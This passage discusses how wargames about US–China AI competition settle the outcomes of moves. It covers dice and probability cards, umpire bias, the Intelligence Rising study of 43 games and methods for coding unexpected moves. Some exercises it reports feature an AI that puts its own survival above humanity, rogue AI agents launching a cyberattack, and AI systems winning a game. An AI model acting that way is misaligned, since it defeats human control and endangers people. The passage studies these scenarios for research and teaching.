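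Voting reveals something about the politics of a move but discards the players' probability estimates. If each of the five players votes for the outcome they consider more likely, only the one who said 70 percent supports the bargain, and it fails. A group that always votes this way will never see an event that most of its members consider unlikely, which is a serious loss in a game meant to uncover surprises.

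The choice of method makes a large difference to the inspection bargain, although the players give the same reasons each time:

| Method | Chance that the bargain succeeds |
|---|---|
| Engle's plain rule | 58% |
| One point for each reason | 72% |
| One point for each reason, two for the expulsion objection | 58% |
| Umpire calls it a weak argument, on Lo's table | 33% |
| Mean of the players' estimates | 37% |
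| Median of the players' estimates | 30% |
| Majority vote | Fails without a roll |

Different invented estimates would narrow or widen the gap between 72 and 30 percent. But the counting rule includes no check on whether anyone believes the result. An umpire who uses it could also ask everyone present for a quick estimate and reconsider the points if the two figures are far apart.

### What the roll settles

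Suppose the group counts reasons and the player, needing a 6, rolls an 8. The inspectors move in and the laboratory gets its licenses. Both are now established facts, and the penalty on the laboratory's planned run ends. A player may later argue that the bargain collapses, but Mouat discourages simple reversals because they make a poor story. That advice suits a recreational game better than a research game, where the sponsor might need to see an inspection agreement collapse.

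The score can also indicate how well the move went. Mouat treats a double six as an especially notable success and a double one as a possible disaster. His slides also include a category of "unfortunate success", which in the example might mean the inspectors arrive and immediately find something that embarrasses both governments.

If the roll fails, Congress blocks the licenses because China could expel the inspectors after delivery. Under Engle's plain rule, a failed action can never happen in that game. A more lenient umpire might let the player try again, but an action with a 30 percent chance per attempt has a 66 percent chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. The umpire should therefore ask what has changed since the last attempt, such as a new clause that lets the supplier disable the chips remotely.

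Dividing a move into stages has the opposite effect. Under Mouat's rules, a big project can require up to three successful arguments. An umpire might make the player argue separately for the agreement, the arrival of the inspectors and the delivery of the chips. If each argument has a 72 percent chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is (26/36)³, or 38 percent. Mouat also gives a bonus to arguments that build on earlier successes. One extra point on each of the second and third stages raises the chance to 50 percent. The umpire can therefore greatly change the bargain's chance of success even if everyone's view of the reasons stays the same. Similarly, the story of a whole game may be improbable even if each event in it was likely.

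Rolling against an opponent also changes the odds. For small battles, Mouat suggests that both sides roll to heighten the tension. If one side needs 6 or more, the other needs 5 or less, and they roll again until exactly one of them succeeds. A group might use this when hackers try to steal a model and a laboratory's security team tries to stop them. But an attacker with a 72 percent chance on a single roll wins this contest 87 percent of the time, because every tie gives the stronger side another try. The umpire should use a single roll if the group has already agreed on the odds.

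Umpires should also check conditional moves with the players before carrying them out. *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022), the proceedings of a US Naval War College forum, reports that the political scientist Reid Pauly described a Cold War role-play exercise in which the Soviet team used nuclear weapons. The team had submitted the strike as a contingency and never got the chance to decide whether to order it. An audience member suggested that the organizers should have asked the team first, since drafting such an order is much easier than giving it. In the AI game, the US government's players might write that they will cancel the licenses if China expels the inspectors. If China does so, the umpire should ask the players whether they still want to cancel the licenses.

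### Eloquence and rank

Some of the strongest criticism of judged odds comes from people who run matrix games. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) uses these games frequently and supported the design of a construction kit for them. In Dstl's *Beyond the Matrix* (2023), one of its designers warns that the format rewards people who speak clearly and argue confidently in front of a group. The most senior or most expert person can push out other views, and newcomers may find the public judgment of their ideas hostile. The designer also reports that umpires judge similar actions quite differently, sometimes within one game. These observations come from practice rather than experiments, and the designer adds that a well-designed matrix game can avoid many of the problems.

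*Matrix Game SWOT Analysis* (2016), a summary of the format's strengths and weaknesses, also lists the format's dependence on skill with language. In a game about the United States and China, that could give native English speakers an advantage unrelated to the strength of their side.

Counting reasons gives less articulate players some protection, because a clumsily worded reason earns the same point as an elegant one. The umpire still has to recognize the clumsy reason, so restating each reason in one short sentence before setting the odds helps. Mouat interrupts people who interrupt others, and in a show of hands he has the most senior people vote last. When an argument becomes heated, he switches to the probability cards, because a ruling from the umpire could make players lose faith in the result. The cards hide everyone's rank while they make their estimates, but what a senior player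 said a few minutes earlier may still influence them.

The umpire has more influence on a game than any player. In *Adjudication*, a paper on war games in general, Downes-Martin (2013) shares the UK Ministry of Defence's concern about dominant umpires and argues that designers wrongly treat umpires as impartial controllers. He finds common adjudication methods unreliable for new problems where there is little experience or data to draw on, and AI competition is one of these. If he is right, the umpire's judgments and the reasons for them should be treated as part of the game's findings, along with the players' moves.

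Downes-Martin also blames the choice to make the players' decisions the main output of a game. Pete Pellegrino, who leads adjudication for the Naval War College's war games, took nearly the opposite view at the 2022 forum, where he told designers to look at the decisions and not at what the adjudicators produce. His advice works well for the first turn, when the Chinese laboratory's willingness to admit inspectors is interesting whatever the bargain's odds of success. It works less well in later turns, because players are then responding to whether the bargain succeeded, which depends partly on somebody's estimate of those odds.

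### Reasons counted twice

Mouat says players quite often restate an accepted reason in slightly different words to gain another point. For example, the Chinese laboratory's player has already argued that her laboratory badly needs the chips, and she might add that it cannot finish its planned training run without them. This tells the group nothing new, but if the umpire accepts it as a fourth reason, her chance of success rises from 72 to 83 percent.

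The umpire can check whether two reasons overlap by imagining that one is false and asking whether the other would still hold. If the laboratory found another source of chips, its need for licenses and its trouble with the training run would both disappear, so they count as one reason. The dialogue between the governments would still exist, so it counts separately. The two objections also count separately, because an agreement to disable the chips if China expelled the inspectors would answer one of them, but Congress could still worry about training at another cluster.

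Probability cards don't require anyone to count arguments, but repetition can still skew the estimate because a person who hears the same reason three times may give it more weight without noticing. The umpire can reduce this risk by merging duplicates aloud before anyone chooses a card.

### Disagreement among experts

Bringing in experts doesn't always settle the odds. Pellegrino described how players in large naval games see results that contradict their own experience and conclude that the adjudicators don't know what they are doing. The adjudicators think the same of the players. One of these games produced an average of 683 orders per move, which the adjudicators had to turn into a coherent account in about two hours. Both groups gained their expertise in peacetime, so they had little direct experience of the wars in the games. Specialists in AI competition are in a similar position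 when they judge an inspection agreement that no laboratory has tried.

Jeremy Sepinsky of CNA was more optimistic. According to Burns and colleagues' summary of his talk "Leaving the Matrix Behind", he argued that experts who debate an outcome will eventually compromise on a plausible one, and that this is more robust than relying on dice alone. He was discussing "matrix-style" or narrative games in general, and the summary does not mention Engle's rules. The method he proposed also settles outcomes by expert debate, so his claim applies only indirectly to a game in which players give reasons and then roll.

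Compromise can also hide the reason for a disagreement. Suppose two specialists put the chance of the inspection bargain at 5 percent because they think Congress would never trust China, and two others put it at 65 percent because they think Congress would welcome a look inside the cluster. The average is 35 percent, an estimate that none of them holds. It also leaves out the most useful result of the discussion, that the bargain's prospects depend on how Congress would react. The umpire should write down both estimates and the question about Congress before using the average for the roll.

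If a disputed ruling changes the rest of the game, the group could return to that point and play on from the other outcome. *Adjudication*, background material for a wargaming course in Australia, discusses this option and its drawbacks. Players cannot forget what happened the first time, so someone who got into trouble by being aggressive may become cautious. Analysts may also confuse events from the two versions. A fresh game with different odds avoids some of these problems but takes longer.

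Dstl's designers set the odds before play in *Contested*, which they describe as essentially a matrix game with rigid adjudication. The game comes with a long list of actions and a booklet that gives each action's possible effects and chances of success. Experts reviewed the booklet, and anyone can inspect or change it. This lets the experts deal with their disagreements carefully before the game starts. But if the booklet did not cover inspections in return for chips, someone would still have to judge that bargain during play.

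### Distrust of dice

A senior official who has spent ten minutes discussing an inspection agreement may not want to settle the matter by rolling a pair of dice. Mouat has met many people who associate dice with children's games, don't understand probability, or cannot tell risk from gambling. He also mentions cultural objections, citing China as an example, which matters in a game about AI with Chinese participants.

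He replies that a player who dislikes dice only has to produce an argument that everyone agrees cannot fail. If it could fail, something has to determine whether it does, and a spreadsheet's random numbers or a shuffled pack of cards would work as well as dice. In his experience, special forces soldiers and senior commanders roll without complaint, so he asks them to go first. He also hands the dice to the player who made the argument and asks whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the player can use the turn to prepare. The Chinese laboratory, for example, could first negotiate a way to disable the chips, which would remove the strongest objection but delay the bargain by three months.

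This is a good answer to people who find dice undignified, but a weaker one to the complaint that a single roll can change the course of the whole game. With a 72 percent chance of success, the inspection bargain still fails in more than a quarter of games, and a sponsor who watches one of those may conclude that such bargains do not work. Any evidence about that lies in the reasons and the estimated odds, not in the roll. Mouat accepts that chance can be a distraction when the players' decisions matter most, and that many successful games do without it. A group that only wants to know how two governments would handle the inspections could declare that the bargain succeeded and continue.

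### Independent estimates and open debate

Mouat defends the probability cards mainly by arguing that crowds often estimate better than individuals. He takes four conditions for this from James Surowiecki's popular book: people need to have different information or interpretations, form their opinions independently, be able to draw on specialized knowledge, and have some way to combine their judgments. The cards provide the last of these. Independence is harder to achieve because everyone has just heard the same arguments.

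A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each estimate typically misses the true chance by *s* = 20 points, and the *n* players are equally likely to guess too high or too low. If *r* is the correlation between any two players' errors, the typical error of their mean is:

*s* × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

With five independent players, *r* is 0 and the typical error falls from 20 points to 9. If the debate has pushed the players in the same direction, so that *r* is 0.5, the error falls only to 15. At that correlation, even a hundred players would leave an error of 14 points. Inviting more people therefore helps little if they all base their estimates on the same persuasive speech. Dstl's designer similarly warned that the cards could reinforce group-think.

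Mouat knows about this problem and cites Harri Oinas-Kukkonen's conjecture that too much communication can make a group less intelligent. He therefore keeps the arguments short and bans discussion while people choose their cards. These rules reduce players' influence on each other but cannot make their estimates fully independent. Banning debate altogether would not make sense, because the estimates would be independent but less informed. A player who knows nothing about export licenses will make a better estimate after someone explains how Congress could block them.

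A group can get some of both benefits by estimating twice. The players write down one estimate when they hear the proposed action and another after they hear the reasons. If the first estimates for the inspection bargain ranged from 10 to 80 percent and the second all lay between 60 and 70, the umpire could ask which reason changed people's minds. A new fact about licensing would justify the change, but a confident speech by the most senior person would not. The second estimate adds perhaps a minute per argument. This suggestion is based on reasoning, not on a trial in matrix games.

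Even players who estimate independently would not get the feedback on accuracy that forecasters usually get. Mouat's support for crowds comes partly from research on intelligence analysis and prediction, where judgments can eventually be checked against events. Nobody can check whether 30 percent was the correct chance for an imaginary bargain in 2027, so players cannot learn from the game whether they are consistently too hopeful about inspections or too pessimistic about Congress. A group could test its judgment by having the same players estimate the chances of a few real events whose outcomes will be known within months, such as whether the next round of US–China talks takes place on schedule, and comparing the estimates with what happens.

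## How games with fixed rules handle the same competition

A group that distrusts estimates made during play can write down the costs and odds beforehand. The best documented attempt to do this for AI competition is Intelligence Rising, the role-play exercise about the race to develop advanced AI. Its designers wrote rules for some parts of the race and left the rest to a facilitator.

### Intelligence Rising

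The game began as free role-play. In 2017 Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), took part in a three-person exercise in Oxford about the future of AI. He, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher developed the idea over the next two years. According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, participants in this early version could play many kinds of powerful actors and do whatever they liked, and an expert narrated the results. Each turn covered two years. The story usually ended with radically transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did.

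A larger group wrote the first structured version in 2019. CSER says the rules make games more consistent, let a wider range of people take part fully and reduce the expertise a facilitator needs, but it gives no measurements of these benefits.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (*Futures*, 2025) describes the structured game, in which two teams play the governments of the United States and China and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn, every team chooses two policy actions and divides its research capacity among AI projects. A team can propose any policy action, but the limit of two forces it to prioritize. Teams commit to their choices before they know what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then resolves everything at once. In a matrix game, by contrast, each player has heard the earlier arguments and can respond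 to them within the same turn.

Research follows a technology tree, a chart of which discoveries make others possible. In the online version, one branch covers language and models of the world, and the other covers AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Each team has scores for military strength ("hard power"), influence ("soft power"), hacking ability ("cyber power") and budget. Discoveries change these scores. In the introductory slides for players, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, for example, a general language model adds a point of talent and automated propaganda adds a point of soft power.

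According to the same slides, a team wins if one of its scores is 3 points above the next highest for a full turn, or if it safely develops a transformative technology. Everyone loses if a global stability score falls to zero or if anyone develops such a technology without enough safety measures.

To resolve an action, the facilitator rolls several six-sided dice and counts each 5 or 6 as a success. The slides leave out how many dice a team rolls. If each point a team spends buys one die, and one success is enough, then the chance of success with *n* dice is 1 − (2/3)ⁿ, which is 33 percent with one die, 56 with two, 70 with three and 80 with four. Under these assumptions, a team can improve its odds by spending more points, whereas a player in a matrix game has to make a better argument.

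Even with all these numbers, Intelligence Rising is a semi-rigid game, because the facilitator judges the open policy actions. The three facilitators sometimes judged them differently, for example when a government tried to nationalize a company. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and they had to accept his judgment.

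### The study of 43 games

Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling nearly 200 hours of play. Their paper reports what they remember and think about those games. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not facilitated any of them, gave each facilitator a summary of their own games and asked them to answer three questions separately. He then led a session in which they sorted their answers into groups. Facilitators had filled in forms after only 17 of the games, and the summaries drew on these. For the other games, the facilitators relied on memory and on reports to clients, which existed for about a quarter of all the games. The word "often" in the paper therefore usually reflects an impression rather than a count.

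The facilitators identified twelve recurring patterns and named a related rule or game component for most of them.

| Recurring pattern | Related rule or component |
|---|---|
| Teams spy on and hack one another | Cyber power, secret actions |
| Several teams reach transformative AI on the last turn | Research progress, a separate safety roll for each team |
| Companies race and leave safety until late | Victory conditions, research capacity |
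| The runner-up attacks the leader | Victory conditions, power scores |
| Companies side with their own government | The choice of teams |
| Taiwan often matters but seldom decides the game | Hard power, chips |
| Cooperation is hard and usually comes from government intervention | An optional check on whether parties keep a treaty |
| Governments react slowly and stability falls | Harms that new technologies cause, the stability score |
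| American elections disrupt long-term plans | A dice roll every two turns |
| The US government and companies argue over autonomous weapons | Weapons in the technology tree |
| Teams accumulate talent and other research resources | Research capacity |
| Disrupting the chip supply slows AI without stopping it | Open actions that reduce research capacity |

The rules help to produce some of these patterns. The American team worries about elections partly because it faces one every two turns. Governments fall behind because the designers built the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early. The designers also made technology advance faster than their own median forecasts so that players would consider that progress might be quicker than expected. They later found this pace surprisingly accurate, which supports the technology tree but is not evidence that governments would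 fall behind.

Other patterns seem to come from the players. No rule required the Chinese company's players to work with the Chinese government, yet the two teams spent most of their turns planning together at the same table. Players also portrayed China as more predictable than the United States and at least as careful about AI safety, and the paper doesn't link this to any rule. Since the players came mainly from Europe and North America, this portrayal is better evidence of what they believe about China than of what China would do. The facilitators noticed that many players were more comfortable in Western roles, and that even Americans had trouble switching from a Democratic president to a Republican one.

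The decisions that facilitators put directly to players are more informative. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy transformative AI a chance to delay because of safety concerns. No team took it, although many players already knew a lot about AI risk. Some teams did pause development before reaching that stage, and the facilitators associate these pauses with better endings. Players therefore seem to have found it easier to stop when they were further from deployment. The victory conditions may explain part of this, because a team that waits can lose to one that doesn't. After an early online game, a player who had represented the United States wished for a victory that all the teams could share, because the rules didn't reward his attempts to cooperate.

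Players on government teams could propose any policy, but they often struggled to think of effective regulation, and some were still dealing with misinformation when companies were close to transformative AI. The facilitators took this as a reason for governments to consult outside experts early. Matrix games could have the same problem, because they also depend on players to come up with ideas. The setting may matter too, since the facilitators found players more creative in person, where teammates could debate. In Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*, Gruetzemacher said that people in online games tended to lose interest or answer emails.

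The paper acknowledges its own biases. The same three people helped design the game, ran it and wrote up the results. They are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and they regularly exchanged lessons, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. At least 39 of the 43 groups included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. These players' knowledge makes the actions more realistic, but many of them arrived with similar ideas about how an AI race would go.

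Some important developments never came up because the game had no place for them. The company teams represented giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft, but the facilitators thought small start-ups were building the most innovative AI. Start-ups appeared only as sudden events that the facilitator introduced. The facilitators say the game also missed Sam Altman's growing role and the rise of firms that release open models. These gaps all concern who is in the game, so a matrix game with a fixed cast could have them too. Adding roles isn't a simple remedy, because when the designers tried extra teams in the free-form years, those that could neither develop advanced AI nor regulate it had few useful actions and rarely changed the outcome. In the example game, the chip-producing state avoids this problem only because everybody wants its chips.

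Intelligence Rising's effect on players is less well documented than the stories they produced. The facilitators believe players leave with a better sense of how quickly AI could change the world and how easily others can upset a plan. A more rigorous evaluation, based on surveys and interviews, was still under way when the paper appeared. Since the game is mainly for teaching, that evaluation would be better evidence of whether it works than another list of storylines.

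### Other AI exercises

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* forecast, runs a tabletop exercise that fixes a different part of the race, the pace of AI progress. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes playing the AI system in a game with about a dozen people. Each half-hour round covered a few months, and AI abilities grew as forecast whatever the players did. A dice roll determined the AI's values, which in Adler's game led it to put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. The players chose their own actions, guided by a facilitator from the project.

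Fixing the pace of progress lets players concentrate on how institutions react, but it keeps them from exploring what else could speed AI up or slow it down. The dice determine whether the system is dangerous, so the AI's player doesn't have to decide. Adler points out that his plans were probably worse than a real superintelligence's would be, a limit that no rule can remove.

Two later games suggest how much the starting situation matters. In one, a cautious US government led an international agreement to pause AI, and the humans won easily. In the other, China was the cautious power, and the AI systems won easily. A participant in both thought China had little to offer an American government that didn't share its concerns, because the United States had more computing power and influence. An organizer thought the Chinese side could have played more aggressively. With only one game of each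 kind, either explanation could be right.

The same participant reported being surprised that Taiwan's chip factories became even more important after missile strikes destroyed many data centers. For example, if a month's production normally added 3 percent to the world's stock of AI chips, it would add 9 percent after strikes destroyed two thirds of that stock. A designer could put this calculation into a rulebook, but would first have to anticipate that someone might bomb data centers and leave the factories alone.

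The Endgame, designed by D. Scott Phoenix, has far fewer rules. About 40 people at a test in Berkeley, California, played AI companies, governments, investors, the public and the AI itself. They declared their actions over three rounds, and a game master decided what happened. The public's team complained for two rounds and then attempted a coup against the US government, which was never resolved. A game designer who took part liked the concept but found it hard to tell what the game master would allow. A company could announce a new model without using any resources, and players disagreed about whether the AI team represented an independent superintelligence or people misusing one. He proposed limiting actions with stocks of capital, talent, computing power, infrastructure and chip-making capacity. He objected more to actions that used no resources than to players' freedom to choose their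 own actions, and a matrix game could adopt such stocks without giving players a list of actions.

Other exercises barely resolve moves at all. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario in which rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack. Players take the roles of the senior US national security officials who advise the president. They discuss the options and recommend a response. The scenario belongs to a series from RAND's AGI center, which has run hundreds of such simulations, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*. Because each group faces the same scenario, their recommendations can be compared, but nobody carries the recommendations out, so no rival can respond to them. In Contrary Research's AI race game, teams submit decisions privately and an AI game master decides the results without dice. That game still isn't bound by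 fixed rules, because the outcome depends on a judgment made during play.

None of these exercises runs entirely on fixed rules, so they cannot show directly how a complete rulebook would handle an unforeseen move. A worked example can at least show what the difficulties are.

### The inspection bargain under fixed rules

Suppose a designer gives the example game fixed rules. A laboratory may train a model, hire researchers, buy chips, steal a rival's secrets or lobby a government. A government may fund research, change its export rules or sign a treaty. Each move uses a set amount of resources and has fixed odds of success. The Chinese laboratory's player again wants to offer foreign inspectors lasting access to its largest cluster in return for export licenses, but can't because the rules don't include that move. Under open adjudication, the same offer's chance of success ranged from zero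 to 72 percent, depending on who judged it and how.

If the umpire bars the Chinese player's offer to open her laboratory to inspection, she still needs chips or a way to manage without them, so she might try to steal a rival's secrets instead. The record would then show the laboratory choosing theft, which an analyst could easily mistake for evidence that laboratories short of chips become aggressive. Asking players what they would have done without the list of permitted moves would expose the mistake, but the game would still not show how the American side would have responded to the offer.

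The umpire could also treat the bargain as lobbying, the nearest listed move. If the laboratory spends three points, rolls three dice and needs one success, its chance is 70 percent, which is close to the 72 percent from counting reasons only by coincidence. Spending a fourth point would raise the chance to 80 percent, even if Congress were certain that China would expel the inspectors. Success would loosen the export rules without bringing in any inspectors, so the United States would give up chips for nothing, and no later move could involve the inspectors' findings. Treating the offer as a treaty would preserve the idea of a mutual promise, but the laboratory is not a government and would get no chips from it.

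A rulebook with smaller moves would do better. If the list included "admit inspectors" and "grant a license", the players could trade one for the other without a rule for the bargain. They would also discover that the order matters, because the US government could keep the chips after China admits inspectors, or China could expel the inspectors after it receives the chips. This is a good result for a rule-bound game, and the players could study it repeatedly under identical conditions, but only if the designer had thought to include inspectors.

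Finally, the rules could let the umpire decide any move they don't list, which makes the game semi-rigid. Intelligence Rising already has procedures that a facilitator could adapt. When an American team tries to nationalize a company, facilitators may require a roll on the country's internal stability to represent opposition in Congress. The same roll could decide whether Congress accepts the bargain. After a treaty, the facilitator can also ask each party in secret whether it will comply, and indicates how easy cheating would be given the effort put into verification. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or share the development of transformative AI, at least one important party usually defected.

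This secret question handles one of the objections better than a matrix game does. In the matrix game, the possibility that China might expel the inspectors lowers the odds before anyone acts. In Intelligence Rising, the Chinese players would have to decide whether to cheat, knowing that inspectors at one cluster cannot see another. Their choice is more direct evidence of how they would behave in the role than the group's guess. But another facilitator might leave out the roll for Congress or make cheating harder, so two games with the same rulebook could diverge because of a ruling on a move nobody had planned for.

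After the game, the designer can add the missing move. The makers of Intelligence Rising did something similar when a participant asked for separate rules on computing power. A designer can therefore run an open game first and use moves from it in a rule-bound game later, though every addition makes the new version harder to compare with the old one.

### What rules give in return

Fixed rules apply the consequences of players' actions consistently. In the example game, the chip-producing state's output falls a fifth short of orders, so if customers order 100 units, it can supply only 80. If the inspection bargain gives the Chinese laboratory 10 of these, everyone else has to share the remaining 70. Rules that track each player's chips enforce this limit automatically. In a matrix game, each laboratory might successfully argue for more chips, and the umpire might not notice that together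 they now own more than the factories can make.

Strict limits can also produce odd results. In the early online game of Intelligence Rising, the United States led an agreement to stop most research that would make AI more capable. Alphabet's team then openly broke it by starting research toward human-level AI. By the time one of the American players realized what Alphabet was researching, his team had used both of its actions for the turn and could not stop it. A real government can drop everything in an emergency, though it can also be too busy to react. The facilitator, who was also surprised, wrote afterwards that he should have used dice to decide whether Alphabet could keep its research secret.

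Fixed rules save less time than one might expect. Looking up a price is faster than debating it, and teams in Intelligence Rising choose their actions simultaneously. The slides allow four to six rounds of about 30 minutes each, so four teams taking two policy actions per round take 32 to 48 in a game. Axios puts the usual length of a game at four to five hours, including time for research and negotiation. The example matrix game produces 36 arguments in three hours. Rules seem to save time mainly by letting each turn cover a longer period. A game of Intelligence Rising spans ten years or more, while the matrix game covers a year and a half.

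Written rules also let critics see what a designer has assumed. TIME reports that the makers of Intelligence Rising expect extremely powerful AI within a few years, think it is likely to be dangerous, and have built this view into the rules. Someone who disagrees could slow down the technology tree and replay the game to see whether companies still neglect safety. An umpire's opinion is harder to change in this way because the umpire may not be able to state it exactly. But critics need access to the rules, and when readers asked for the complete rules after the early online game, the developers could offer only introductory slides because many rules were still changing.

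When points and dice determine the odds, the rules protect quieter players because speaking confidently doesn't earn extra dice. Talking still matters when teams negotiate, and players who know the rules have an advantage. In the online game, the player representing China had played before. He began secretly building up cyber power on the first turn and later called his head start a little unfair to the others. When he retyped a draft of the international agreement, he also left out a clause that would have banned China from hacking. The American player was in a hurry and signed without noticing. No list of moves would have included this trick, which was possible only because the rules left negotiation open.

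### Rules, players or the subject itself

A story that keeps recurring in Intelligence Rising could reflect how AI competition works, what the rules reward, or what the players already believe. Playing more games of the same kind cannot separate these explanations, because the 43 games already share similar rules and similar players. Agreement with the other exercises helps a little. Conflict between the United States and China also broke out in The Endgame, which had no technology tree or power scores. But many of the people who design and play these games belong to the same circle of AI safety researchers and have read the same forecasts.

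None of these published accounts compares open and fixed formats using the same AI scenario and similar players. The case for either format therefore rests on reasoning and on experience with different games. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising want other teams to build AI role-plays and want to hear from players in other parts of the world. If companies still put off safety work in a game without victory conditions, played by people from outside the AI safety community, the rules and the players would be less likely explanations for the delay.

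Until somebody tries this, a group can use fixed rules for what it knows well and argument for the rest. In the example game, it knows how many chips exist and roughly how long a factory takes to build, so it can put these into fixed accounts that no argument can override. It knows much less about what two governments might offer each other for those chips, so it should leave the offers open to argument. Players could then still attempt the inspection bargain, and if it succeeded, some other laboratory would get fewer chips.

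## Recording moves and judging which were unexpected

A group that has played the example game may believe it discovered the inspection bargain. Whether it did depends on whose expectations count, because the designer may never have thought of foreign inspectors, while an arms control specialist would suggest them right away.

| Unexpected by | How to check | The inspection bargain |
|---|---|---|
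| The designer | Look in the designer's notes | Unexpected if the notes cover only buying and stealing chips |
| The other players | Ask them before anyone rolls | Familiar to the two governments' players, who negotiated it |
| Subject experts | Have them list moves before play | Depends on whether any of them knows arms control |
| A rulebook or formal race model | Look through its options | Unexpected if laboratories can only train, hire, buy, steal or lobby |

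Absence from a model is the easiest of these to establish, but it is the weakest evidence that a move was unexpected. A model that lets laboratories choose only between speed and safety leaves out even ordinary moves, such as hiring a lawyer. Whether a move surprises the players depends on who is playing. Dstl's designer warns that matrix games drift toward the subjects their players know best, so a group without an export lawyer could be surprised by a routine licensing move. A panel of experts is a stricter test, and the group can set the standard in advance. From here on, an unexpected move is one that is absent from a list of expected moves written before play.

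Such a move is new relative to the list, but it may be implausible or inconsequential. The table gives four possible moves from the example game.

| Move | New | Plausible | Consequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US government tightens its chip export rules | No | Yes | Yes |
| The leading US laboratory moves to a ship to escape regulation | Yes | No | Yes, if it worked |
| The trailing US laboratory publishes its evaluators' reports in Chinese | Yes | Yes | No |
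| The chip-producing state publishes every order it receives | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A sponsor looking for surprises wants moves like the last one. If the group reports only the number of new moves, the ship and the translated reports count as much as that move does.

### The list and the log

Suppose four experts who will not play receive the same briefings as the players. Each separately writes down five moves for each of the six roles. That makes 120 entries, and merging the duplicates leaves perhaps 50. Each entry should name the actor, the action and the intended effect, because "China responds" would match almost anything. The organizer notes how many experts thought of each move, then seals the list.

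The number of unexpected moves depends on the length of the experts' list. Experts who get an hour will write down more moves than experts who get ten minutes, so fewer of the players' moves will be unexpected. A group that publishes its count should therefore also publish the list, the number of experts, and the time they had.

A list written before play also goes out of date. By the fourth turn, some moves will be missing from it only because they respond to events that nobody could have foreseen. For example, if the inspectors find a hidden training run, the US government will obviously threaten to cancel the licenses. To separate obvious reactions from real surprises, the experts can read the new facts after each turn and write down what they expect next. A move that appears only on a later list still counts as unexpected, but the report should mark it as predictable once the situation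 arose.

During play, a recorder logs every argument. The entry for the inspection bargain might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Turn and role | 2, Chinese laboratory |
| Who first suggested it | The laboratory's player, while negotiating with the US government |
| Action and effect | Admit permanent inspectors; receive enough chips to start the planned run within two turns |
| Reasons | Need for chips; existing AI dialogue; US laboratories' pledge on evaluators |
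| Objections | China could expel the inspectors; they would see only one cluster |
| Estimates | 15, 25, 30, 45 and 70 percent |
| Method and score needed | Count of reasons, 6 or more on two dice |
| Roll and result | 8, success |
| Earlier facts used | The dialogue, the evaluators' pledge, the chip shortage |

The log should also include failed arguments and proposals that players withdrew or the umpire refused. Refusals matter because an umpire may rule out the moves that the sponsor wants to find. Mitchard and Ng (2010), in *Composing Effective Environments for Concept Exploration in a Multi-Agency Context*, warn adjudicators against removing a path merely because it seems unlikely in their own culture. They also found it hard to stop experts from feeding ideas to the players, so the log should show who first suggested each move.

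The umpire is too busy to keep this log. *Matrix Game Methodology* (Zegers, 2011) reports that facilitators and observers in a series of Olympic security exercises became absorbed in the debate and missed things. The organizers found a dedicated note-taker most useful. In the closing discussions, the note-taker typed on a projected screen so participants could correct the wording at once. Dstl's designer adds that when nobody documents the umpire's judgments properly, analysts can't tell afterwards why events happened or how easily they might have gone differently.

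### Two coders and an agreement score

Two people who did not play now compare the log with the list. They work separately, turn by turn, from a copy of the log that leaves out the odds, rolls and results. Before they start, they agree on what counts as a match. A sensible rule is that the actor, the action and the intended effect must all be the same, while details such as dates and sums of money may differ.

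Suppose they sort the game's 36 arguments as follows:

| | Coder B: unexpected | Coder B: expected |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: unexpected | 6 | 2 |
| Coder A: expected | 4 | 24 |

They agree on 30 of the 36 arguments, or 83 percent. That sounds impressive, but both coders call most moves expected, so they would often agree by luck. Coder A calls 8 of the 36 moves unexpected and Coder B calls 10 unexpected. If each had scattered those labels at random, they would agree on this share of the moves:

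(8/36 × 10/36) + (28/36 × 26/36) = 0.62

A common score called Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the coders filled:

(0.83 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.56

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With so few moves, changing a few labels can shift the score considerably. If Coder B changed two of the four disputed "unexpected" labels to "expected", the score would rise to 0.68. The report should therefore print the whole table and state that the game produced between 6 and 12 unexpected moves, since both coders found 6 unexpected and at least one coder found 12 unexpected.

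It is worth reading why the coders disagreed as well as counting how often they did. Suppose the experts predicted that the US government would demand inspections in return for chips, but in the game the Chinese laboratory offered that deal. Coder A might call this a match because the deal is the same. Coder B might not, because nobody predicted that the laboratory would propose it. Coder B is right under the agreed rule, but the sponsor learns more from the coders' reasons, which show that the experts foresaw the deal and were wrong about who would propose it.

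Experts who have not seen the results can then judge how plausible each unexpected move is. They need to judge both whether the actor would attempt the move and whether it would work. The odds in the log are only for whether it would work. For example, a Chinese laboratory might be able to admit foreign inspectors but never want to.

To measure a move's consequences, the coders can count how many later arguments used it as a reason or an objection. This count favors early moves, since no arguments follow those made in the last turn. The experts can judge the consequences of late moves instead.

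All this takes perhaps a day of work after a three-hour game. It also measures only one run, and a move's absence from one run is weak evidence of how often other groups would make it.

### What the defense studies recorded

People often cite three defense studies of games called matrix games as evidence, so it matters what the studies measured. None of the three counted new ideas against a list written beforehand.

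Zegers describes three games that scientists from Defence Research and Development Canada ran for the people planning marine security for the 2010 Winter Olympics in Vancouver. Police, navy, coast guard and other officials played their own organizations. Each turn, the facilitators presented events such as an oil spill or a suspicious passenger on a ferry, and the participants wrote what they would do, why, with what resources and with what side effects.

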